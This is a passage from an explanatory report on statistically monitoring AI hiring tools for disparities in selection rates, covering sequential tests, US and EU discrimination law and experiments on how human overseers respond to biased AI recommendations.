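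new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this window's gap − allowance)

The allowance is the gap that the employer is willing to ignore. Any gap above the allowance adds to a running total, and an alert fires when the total passes an alarm level. Suppose every window has a gap of 0.13, the allowance is 0.11 and the alarm level is 0.10. Each window adds 0.02, so the totals are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The alert fires at the sixth window, because the fifth total only equals the alarm level. A rule that judged each window separately and fired at 0.15 would never have triggered an alert.

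Those settings come from *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, which tested them only on a simulated shift. They would be useless for the screening tool because its gap of 0.06 never exceeds the allowance.

A common choice is to set the allowance halfway between an acceptable gap and the gap worth detecting, which gives an allowance of 0.03 here. With monthly windows and an alarm level of 0.05, a standard approximation puts false alerts at about one in 40 years if the tool is even-handed, and the time to an alert at a little over two months if the true gap is 6 points. The simple rule of alerting below 0.80 detects the same gap in two months on average, but gives a false alert about once in 12 years.

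CUSUM guarantees only a long average time between false alerts, so a monitor that runs for long enough will eventually raise one. That average holds only if the noise is as small as the employer assumed. If group B's applications fell from 400 to 200 a month and nobody changed the settings, false alerts would come about every five years.

The total must also use signed gaps, with a second total for disparities in the other direction. If the employer instead used the difference between the highest and lowest of ten groups of 100 people, that difference would average 0.14 per window by chance alone. Even with the generous allowance of 0.11, an unbiased tool would typically trigger an alert by the fourth window.

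### Tests that stay valid at every look

Another approach is to pool all the data since launch and test again each month. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals don't suit this approach because they are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If the tool is unbiased and the employer tests the accumulated data at the 5% level every month for a year, the chance of at least one false alert is about 20%, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

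Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solved this with a game. An imaginary sceptic bets that the tool favours one group:

1. She starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next two decisions, one from each group, she chooses a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5, based on the decisions so far.
3. She multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(a − b), where a is 1 if the tool selected the applicant from group A and 0 if not, and b is the same for group B.
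4. She declares the tool unfair if her wealth ever reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alert rate she accepts. For 5%, that is 20.

With a stake of 0.15, the bettor's wealth rises by 15% when the tool selects only the applicant from group A and falls by 15% when it selects only the one from group B. Her wealth doesn't change if the tool selects both or neither. If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, rises and falls are equally likely, so no betting strategy can make her richer on average.

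So her chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. If it were higher, she could stop on reaching 20 and her average wealth would be above 1, which a fair game does not allow. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often she looks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the same reasoning to test whether a model's predicted probabilities remain accurate. It calls each multiplier an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong.

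The sceptic's expected delay in detecting a true gap Δ is at most of the order of (1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)). If the true rates are 30% and 24%, a constant stake of 0.15 would raise her wealth to 20 after about 660 pairs, or seven weeks of applicants from group B. In practice she needs longer, because she has to learn a good stake from the data. But comparing each applicant from group B with the average of four from group A would reduce the ideal figure to about 400 comparisons, or one month.

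Few employers would want an alert for a gap of half a point. Chugg and colleagues allow for a tolerance by running two games at once, one for each direction of the gap, and raising the required wealth in each to 2/α. The less the true gap exceeds the tolerance, the longer the alert takes. With a tolerance of 5 points, the 6-point gap would take more than three years to confirm. A monitor is therefore of little use if the employer sets the tolerance just below the disparity it fears.

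The test still works when the applicants or the tool change, provided that the two selection rates stay equal at every moment while the tool is even-handed. If a gap opens later and persists, the expected delay between its opening and its detection is of the same order as before. The test may miss a gap that opens and then closes.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with a conventional test repeated on successive batches of data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance. Without a correction for repetition, the conventional test was occasionally faster than betting, but only with a false-alert rate of around half or more. With a correction, it kept to the intended false-alert rate on stable data and was usually slower than betting. When the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, even the corrected test sometimes exceeded that rate,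 while the betting test did not.

Guarantees of this kind can fail when real data violate their assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed a related family of detectors on real streams of forecasts, and all 135 runs raised an alarm at every threshold tested. Changing the detector did not help, because the problem was in the assumptions about the data. The paper recommends publishing how often a monitor fires on clean data alongside any claim about its guarantee.

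The employer can run a similar check by shuffling the group labels among people who applied for the same role in the same month, running the monitor on the shuffled records, and repeating this several hundred times. If more than about 5% of the runs raise an alert, something is wrong with the monitor or its assumptions.

Outside auditors may have to pay or get permission for each question they put to a system. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) adapts sequential testing to this case. The auditor sends the system test cases one at a time from a fixed pool and stops as soon as the answers show whether the disparity is within a tolerance. Because the pool is fixed, the result may not hold for current applicants.

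### Error bounds that update with every decision

An overseer may want to know how large the disparity is as well as whether one exists. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that display an estimate and an error bound after every decision. They offer two guarantees:

- A pointwise bound is correct with a probability of, say, 95% at any given moment.
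- A uniform bound has a 95% probability of being correct at every moment, including all future ones.

The difference matters to someone who watches continuously and acts on the worst reading. In one of the paper's examples, a pointwise monitor of a fair coin has at least a 95% chance of being right at each toss, but it is certain to be wrong at some point if it runs forever.

For a simple comparison of selection rates, the pointwise margin of error is √(σ² ÷ (2t) × ln(2/δ)). Here t is the number of pairs with one applicant from each group, δ is the accepted chance of error, and σ is the width of the range of possible results, which is 2 because the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. After one month, or 400 pairs, the margin is 14 points. The margin shrinks to 6 points after about 2,050 pairs, or five months, and a measured gap of 6 points would then no longer be compatible with zero. With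 the uniform formula, the same precision takes about 10,500 pairs, or 26 months.

These bounds are slow to detect a gap because they assume that decisions vary as much as possible, whereas the sceptic adjusts her stakes to the variation she sees. But they give the employer a running estimate of the gap's size. Each update is quick to compute, taking 13 microseconds for the simplest property tested.

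The method assumes a system whose behaviour does not change. It treats decisions as a Markov chain, a process in which the next event depends only on the current state. If some of the state is hidden from the monitor, as an applicant's credit score might be, the monitor also requires an estimate of how quickly the influence of past states fades. Using a cautious estimate in a simulated lending example, Henzinger and colleagues calculate that a useful margin for demographic parity would take about a trillion observations. All their tests used simulated processes, so the results show that the mathematics and the software work, but not how often a real bank or employer would meet the assumptions.

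### Many groups at once

If the tool treats all 80 combinations of sex, ethnic group, age band and disability alike, and the employer tests each one at the 5% level, the employer should expect four false alerts per window. The chance of getting at least one is about 98%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. Running each of the 80 tests at 0.0625% keeps the chance of any false alert in the window below 5%, but each group then needs about 2.3 times as much data for the same chance of detection. In the betting method, the sceptic would have to reach a wealth of 1,600 instead of 20. This takes only about 2.5 times as long because her wealth grows by multiplication.

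Chance affects disparity estimates most in the smallest groups. Some analysts drop these groups, but Lum and colleagues warn that doing so can make already marginalised people even less visible. Keeping them without allowing for chance is no better. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a gap of 1.000, the maximum possible, on the COMPAS data, which fell to 0.296 when groups with fewer than 30 records were excluded.

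*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* keeps every group in the analysis, using a conventional significance test for large groups and a Bayesian interval for small ones. The Bayesian interval combines the data with a starting assumption and remains usable with a handful of cases. It will be very wide for a tiny group, but an overseer who sees a range of 5% to 60% at least knows that the group has not been properly checked.

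The employer could also assign most of its false-alert allowance to a few comparisons chosen in advance, such as sex and ethnicity within each large role, and treat results from the other combinations as leads to investigate. That seems wiser than giving 80 comparisons equal weight, because it preserves statistical power in the tests most likely to detect a disparity.

### Tools that keep changing

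Updates interfere with all these calculations because the pooled data then come from different versions of the tool. Suppose the screening tool selects 30% of both groups for six months, and an update then lowers group B's rate to 24%. Two months later, group B's rate since launch is still 28.5%, and the pooled gap is only 1.5 points.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, asked whether one audit could also cover future updates. In their scheme, the owner tells the auditor which class of models it may switch to. The auditor studies a sample of the current model's decisions, estimates the gap in selection rates and looks for models in the class that have the same gap. The auditor has to find one such model in a "weak" audit and all of them in a "strong" audit. The owner may then switch to any model on the auditor's list without changing the audited result.

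The amount of data needed depends on the required precision ε, the accepted chance of failure δ and the variety of models allowed. For a weak audit of a finite class of N models, the bound is of the order of (18/ε²) × log(8N/δ). With a precision of 5 points, a 5% chance of failure and 1,000 possible models, this is about 86,000 decisions, or 43 months of the employer's applications. Allowing a million models instead of 1,000 raises this number by just over half, but halving ε quadruples it. These are worst-case guarantees, and real audits may need far less data.

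For infinite classes of models, Ajarra and Basu introduce the "SP dimension", named after statistical parity, which is also called demographic parity. It measures how many distinct patterns of treatment between groups the models can produce. An auditor with a finite sample can weakly audit a class only if its SP dimension is finite. The SP dimension never exceeds the corresponding measure of how hard the models are to learn, because an auditor can ignore differences between models that affect both groups in the same way.

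They tested the scheme on COMPAS and on student performance records, starting with a simple statistical model and allowing a switch to a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 samples, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on the student data. An error of 2.3 points would be more than a third of the screening tool's 6-point gap.

The scheme also preserves any existing gap, so if the current tool has a gap of 6 points, the approved replacements have one too. The guarantee applies only to the applicants in the audit sample, so it no longer holds if different people start to apply. Ajarra and Basu leave continuous monitoring to future work.

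For now, an employer can get much of the benefit by logging the model version and starting a new window, CUSUM total or bet with each update, while keeping the old ones for comparison. But each restart discards accumulated evidence. If the company updates its tool every two weeks, the employer sees about 200 applicants from group B per version, well short of the 512 needed to detect a 6-point gap reliably. The employer then has to either pool versions and accept a result that doesn't separate them, or ask the company to run each new version on past applications before releasing it.

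## What a measured disparity shows about discrimination in law

When the monitor raises an alert, the gap between the two groups is probably larger than chance alone would produce. But a selection ratio does not show which practice caused the gap, whether the employer can justify that practice, or whether a less harmful one would have worked as well, and a court would want to know all three. If a single applicant sues, the court also has to know what happened to that applicant, which the ratio does not show either.

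### A lawful 0.80 and an unlawful 0.95

Suppose all the vacancies in the original month are for lorry drivers, and the tool rejects everyone without a heavy-goods licence. In group A, 50% of applicants hold the licence, compared with 40% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence holders | 480 of 800 (60%) | 96 of 160 (60%) | 1.00 |
| No licence | 0 of 800 | 0 of 240 | None selected |
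| All applicants | 480 of 1,600 (30%) | 96 of 400 (24%) | 0.80 |

The licence requirement causes the whole disparity. Nobody may legally drive a lorry without a licence, so the employer would have a strong defence in both the United States and the EU. If the vacancies were for office clerks and someone had copied the requirement from an old advert, the table would be the same but the defence would be weak.

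In another month the tool selects 480 people from group A and 114 from group B, and the ratio of the groups' selection rates is 0.95. Twenty of the 400 applicants from group B have CVs that mention an association for members of their group. The tool learned from old hiring decisions to mark such CVs down, and it rejects all 20. It selects 30% of the other 380, the same rate as for group A. At that rate, six of the 20 would have reached an interview.

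A gap of 1.5 percentage points in one month could easily be due to chance, and few employers would investigate it. Yet the tool is penalising people for something close to a statement of their group. Writing that rule on purpose would be intentional discrimination under American law. But if the software learned it from past decisions, an American applicant would struggle to prove intent, and the employer could point to the reassuring ratio.

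Group figures are also weak evidence about any one person. Only about one in 13 of group B's rejections in the original month reflects the gap, and the ratio does not identify which ones. A rejected applicant needs individual evidence, such as the score, the reasons for it, or a nearly identical applicant from group A who was not rejected. An employer can discriminate against one person even in a month when the ratio is 1.00.

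### Disparate impact in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of claim under it. A disparate treatment claim alleges that the employer treated someone worse because of one of these characteristics. A disparate impact claim concerns a neutral practice that harms one group more than others, and courts have not required proof of intent for it.

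The second kind, disparate impact, goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and Black applicants met these requirements less often. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

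The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that advises the government on law, sets out the steps of a claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
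3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The selection ratio helps only with the first step, and only partly. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery compared the mostly non-white cannery staff with the mostly white staff in other jobs. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison because it did not isolate the hiring practice responsible. An applicant suing over the screening tool would have the same difficulty if the employer logged only final decisions, because the recruiter, rather than the tool, might have caused the gap.

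In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced overall outcome does not excuse a test that screens out one group at an earlier stage. So if the recruiter overrode the tool for enough applicants from group B to equalise the final rates, other rejected applicants from that group could still challenge the tool's recommendations.

Monitoring can also produce evidence for the third step. If the software company tries a version that ignores career breaks, and finds that it predicts interview success equally well with a ratio of 0.92, that result would help an applicant's case. Some employers may prefer not to run such a test, but the applicant can hire an expert to find the alternative.

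These protections also cover majority groups. If group B started to do better than group A because of an irrelevant requirement, applicants from group A could bring the same claim, so a monitor should report gaps in both directions.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Enforcement staff use this threshold to decide where to look. It does not bind courts, and under the guidelines smaller differences can also count if they are statistically and practically significant.

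The rule makes a poor legal boundary, as the screening tool illustrates. The tool's ratio is exactly 0.80, which is not below four-fifths, but selecting 95 people from group B instead of 96 would have lowered it to 0.79. Courts often look at statistical significance instead. The month's gap of 6 points is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, enough to be significant by the usual test. After a year at the same rates, the gap would be about eight standard errors from zero, and the ratio would still be 0.80.

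Where a procedure has an adverse impact, the guidelines expect the employer to validate it, which means gathering evidence that it measures something the job requires. There are three accepted kinds of evidence:

- Criterion-related evidence shows that scores predict performance at work.
- Content evidence shows that the test represents important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist.
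- Construct evidence shows that the test measures a trait, such as attention to detail, that matters for success in the job.

The first kind suits a scoring tool best, but it depends on outcome data that employers often lack. An employer that records how its recruits perform will be much better able to defend a ratio of 0.80 than one that has only the ratio.

### Executive Order 14281 and federal enforcement

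On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set out to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact claims. It could not change Title VII, which only Congress can amend.

The EEOC relied partly on the order when it decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

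The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in the June 2026 opinion that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The Justice Department presented the opinion as another step in carrying out the order. The opinion's main example was New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. The Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

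The opinion keeps disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intent. An employer would only need to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements would count as job-related unless the applicant proved otherwise. The applicant would also have to show that an alternative works as well, including on cost. On this reading, the employer could probably defend the screening tool by showing that it saves time and produces sensible results, regardless of the ratio.

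The difficulty is that the Supreme Court struck down a high-school requirement and an aptitude test in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its test on the day Title VII took effect, so there was a serious risk of hidden discriminatory intent. That history is accurate, but the Court did not base its decision on it. The Court accepted that there was no such intent and said that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices.

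Such an opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Employers can still lose disparate-impact cases, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), although the law firm expects defendants to borrow the opinion's arguments. The opinion does not address age discrimination, which a separate statute covers, so an applicant over 40 could bring a disparate-impact claim about a screening tool without facing these constitutional objections.

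In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. Burrows argues that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, which makes it important to ask whether a tool measures what the job requires. This argument seems strong for screening software in particular, because a rule limited to probable intent would miss a tool that learned to penalise career breaks without anyone wanting it to.

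### Federal records and state law

The EEOC also plans to withdraw rules that produced the data for these comparisons. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) describes plans to withdraw both the Uniform Guidelines and their record-keeping rules. Employers have relied on those rules, together with annual workforce reports, as the legal basis for collecting applicants' race and sex. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal to withdraw the guidelines had gone to the White House for review.

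On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the annual reports in which large companies had counted their employees by race, ethnicity and sex since 1966. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) notes that the reports usually could not prove discrimination, though investigators often consulted them first. The reports covered employees but not rejected applicants, so nobody could calculate a selection ratio from them.

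Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, argued that companies had used the data to favour some groups, and that only lawyers and human resources staff should know the race and sex of a company's employees. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied that erasing the data would make discrimination harder to prove. She had argued in July that employers would still need such data to analyse disparate impact and validate their tests, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026). Keeping group data away from recruiters, as a well-designed monitor already does, can partly address Lucas's concern.

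State law is moving in the opposite direction. The law firm Jackson Lewis lists pay-data reporting in California and Illinois, a workforce reporting law in Massachusetts and new state rules on AI in employment. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. An employer that stopped monitoring because federal agencies had lost interest could still face state regulators and private lawsuits, and would have fewer records to defend itself with.

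### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must notify candidates and post a summary of the audit results, including selection ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

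Few employers seem to publish audit reports or candidate notices. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Each employer judges whether its own tool qualifies, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has ignored the law or decided that it does not apply.

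Official checks have not filled the gap. New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

EU directives define direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It requires no intent, and employers can justify it only in narrow circumstances, such as when a job genuinely requires the characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

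Selecting for the lorry licence would fall under indirect discrimination, and the employer could justify it. Marking down CVs that mention group B's association would probably be direct discrimination, even though nobody planned it. The requirement of necessity also covers the question that American law leaves to the third step, which is whether a less harmful practice would achieve the same aim. If one would, the employer will find it hard to show that its own practice is necessary.

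A claimant in the EU has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. The directives give no figure for a "particular disadvantage". In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected people from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. About 77% of men and 69% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court doubted that this gap was large enough to suggest discrimination, but added that a smaller one could do so if it stayed fairly constant over a long period.

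A monitor is well suited to producing that second kind of evidence. Twelve monthly ratios near 0.90 might persuade a European court, even though a single such ratio would not.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that fixed thresholds fit EU law badly. Courts have deliberately left the standard for discrimination open, so developers cannot program it. Judges decide case by case which people to compare, how large a disadvantage matters and what evidence to accept, and they have often relied on intuition more than numbers.

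The same paper also offers the best defence of statistics, proposing a common measure, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for courts. The measure compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the selected, among people who are alike in some relevant way. In the lorry example, group B makes up 21.3% of everyone rejected and 16.7% of everyone selected. Among licence holders, it makes up 16.7% of both, so the disparity disappears. A judge would still have to decide whether the licence is a fair basis for comparison.

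Setting a threshold in advance is also useful because, without one, an employer can explain away each month's result as it arrives. It is sensible to use the threshold to start an inquiry and leave the legal conclusion to someone who can examine the practice.

### Whether the provider's measure binds the overseer

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that promises selection rates for minority groups of at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's rule, but the overseer may judge the process fair.

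With numbers this small the overseer would be right to hesitate, since one more woman selected would have made the rates equal.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the provider's measure does not bind the overseer, who must consider EU non-discrimination law instead. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 0.95 that satisfies the provider's rule would not excuse an overseer who knew about the penalised CVs.

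The Act gives overseers little help in judging whether a disparity is discrimination. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) count five mentions of fairness in the Act's 144 pages and find no definition of it in the binding text. They argue that human oversight is nonetheless meant to prevent discrimination. If so, an employer cannot leave the judgement to a technician who knows only how to use the dashboard.

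### Facebook's job adverts

Two European decisions concerned a disparity that arose before anyone applied for a job. The campaign group Global Witness investigated who saw job adverts on Facebook when the advertiser had not targeted either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advert for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm delivered job adverts in a discriminatory way. France's equality regulator, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion in October 2025. Neither body's decision has the force of a court judgment. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision, arguing that its algorithms are simply meant to reach the people most interested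 in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine.

Meta's defence concerns the justification for the gap, so it would be unaffected even if the figures were entirely correct. But the comparison with a magazine is weak for jobs, because a reader can pick up any magazine, while a woman who would like to be a mechanic cannot know which adverts Facebook did not show her. Past interest is also a poor guide to who should hear about a vacancy, since it partly reflects which jobs men and women have had access to.

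The case shows the risk of relying on a company's own monitoring. If Meta measured success by how many interested people each advert reached, the skewed delivery could look like good performance. Employers' own logs would not have shown it either. Both rulings followed figures that outsiders had gathered. Researchers have found similar patterns in Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Internal monitoring can still catch problems that outsiders cannot see, but a company has little reason to choose measures that count against its business model.

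### The draft European standard on bias

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The one on bias, prEN 18283, was still a draft when it opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, it requires the provider to:

- identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter;
- choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice;
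- fix the tolerated error before testing;
- record all of this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation.

So the software company sets the measure. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot do best on every measure at once. Fixing the tolerance in advance at least prevents the company from choosing a tolerance that its results already meet.

The draft also puts the burden on the provider to show that a system is acceptable, which could make a large difference when data are scarce. Suppose the company tolerates a gap of 5 points in selection rates and has one month of the employer's applications. The margin of error is about 5 points either way, so even a measured gap of zero would barely pass. With a year of data, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points, and the company could pass with a measured gap of up to 3.5 points. AWS's alert rule, by contrast, favours a system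 with little data.

Testing is mandatory for the training data and the system's output, but only recommended for real-world outcomes. So the company must examine the screening tool's recommendations, but could leave out what happens after recruiters act on them. Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

Applicants will have no right to see the bias profile, which stays between the provider and the authorities. Napolitano objects that people cannot contest a choice they cannot see. The employer has a similar problem, because it needs to know the chosen measure and tolerance to judge whether its monthly figures fall outside that tolerance. The employer would be wise to require the provider to disclose both in the purchase contract.

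## What people do when shown that a system is biased

An alert about a selection ratio of 0.80 helps group B only if the person who reads it then acts differently. In two recent experiments on a similar situation, researchers told people that an AI system might favour certain groups, or displayed its supposed bias on screen, and recorded what they decided. Like most of the evidence on human oversight, these experiments concern people who judge one case at a time rather than people who read group figures on a dashboard.

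### Recruiters and bankers warned about a biased AI

The larger experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran it in three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.
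2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
3. That summer, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI.

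The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

The researchers told users of the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told users of the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination. Both groups saw a table of the AI's preferences and a breakdown of every applicant's grade. In one example, a man received two plus signs for his gender and a woman two minus signs for hers.

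The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and its preferences affected their choices:

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Favoured neither sex | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Neither AI influenced individual choices much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

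A weak influence can still produce a large disparity. If an AI prefers the man in every mixed pair and recruiters choose him 55% of the time, women are selected 45% of the time, which gives a selection ratio of 0.82. Those recruiters reject nearly half of the AI's recommendations, so they could sincerely believe they are thinking for themselves.

Before they started, 51% of the professionals said they preferred male applicants and 60% said they preferred Germans, with Italians and Germans each tending to favour their own nationality. These stated preferences affected their choices to the same degree in all three conditions. So the fair AI neither helped prejudiced users discriminate more precisely, as some researchers had feared, nor restrained them.

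### Why the warning may have had little effect

Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representatives of their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they rarely found out whether their decisions had been right.

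Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but their answers suggest a reason for the result. Recruiters who learn that an AI discriminates do not thereby learn what their employer wants done about it. If the employer in the screening example sends an alert without saying who should respond and how, recruiters may assume that the employer wants them to carry on.

The experiment cannot show whether the warning had any effect. Everyone who used the generic AI received it, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. The professionals might have discriminated even more without the warning.

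The incentives may also have worked against fairness. The professionals earned money by predicting performance and faced no penalty for discriminating. In tests, the generic models were right about 91% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, although the researchers did not check either on a separate set of people. Real recruiters are also under pressure to hire productive people, but they must answer to colleagues, rejected applicants and possibly a court. Adding up numbers is also a crude measure of how well someone would do a job.

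The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases. This is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because none of the professionals saw a summary of their own choices by gender or nationality.

### A bias chart beside each recommendation

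Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise, split equally between Black and white men and women, to grant or deny parole. The parole profiles came from the COMPAS data, altered so that criminal histories were unrelated to sex or race.

Each participant judged some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed the size and direction of the AI's ethnic bias and how much each piece of information contributed to it. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions.

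| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Average accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average gap by race in parole denials (points) | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

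The accuracy gaps by sex and by race more than halved, and Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts had made people fairer. But the number of cases also doubled from each condition to the next, which alone could explain the result.

The researchers measured the size of each participant's gap but not its direction, so chance differences could not cancel out. Making one more mistake about women than about men produced a gap of 25 points for someone who judged four of each, but only 6 points for someone who judged 16 of each. For unbiased participants who were right 60% of the time, chance alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions.

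The reported accuracy gaps are slightly smaller than that, as expected, since easy cases leave less room for chance. The racial gaps in parole denials almost exactly match what chance would produce if participants denied about half of the candidates. With 48 participants, a fall from 27 to 14 points would usually be statistically significant even if nobody's bias had changed.

The results by sex also suggest that the larger number of cases, rather than the information in the charts, caused the change. The charts showed only ethnic bias, and the researchers never told participants that the AI might treat men and women differently, yet the gap by sex shrank about as much as the gap by race. A larger number of cases would produce this pattern.

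Daish and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reported that a simulation with artificial data, run before the study, showed no significant variability from the different numbers of cases, but they gave no figures. A simulation that kept the direction of each gap would have found no difference, because such gaps average zero regardless of the number of cases. The researchers switched to measuring only the size of each gap after pilot studies, so the simulation may not have tested the measure they used in the study, though this is unclear from the paper.

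They also reported that the charts improved decisions to deny parole. The average share of denials that were correct rose from 45% to 53% and then 63%. But half of the candidates in each condition had reoffended and about 60% of all decisions were correct, so at least 55% of all denials taken together must have been correct. The averages of 45% and 53% are probably too low because they include percentages from participants who denied parole to few or no people, which happens more often with 8 cases than with 32.

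The researchers produced the charts with a random number generator rather than a real AI, and balanced the recommendations so that half were right. This let them control what participants saw, but it meant that the charts could not help anyone work out which recommendations to reject.

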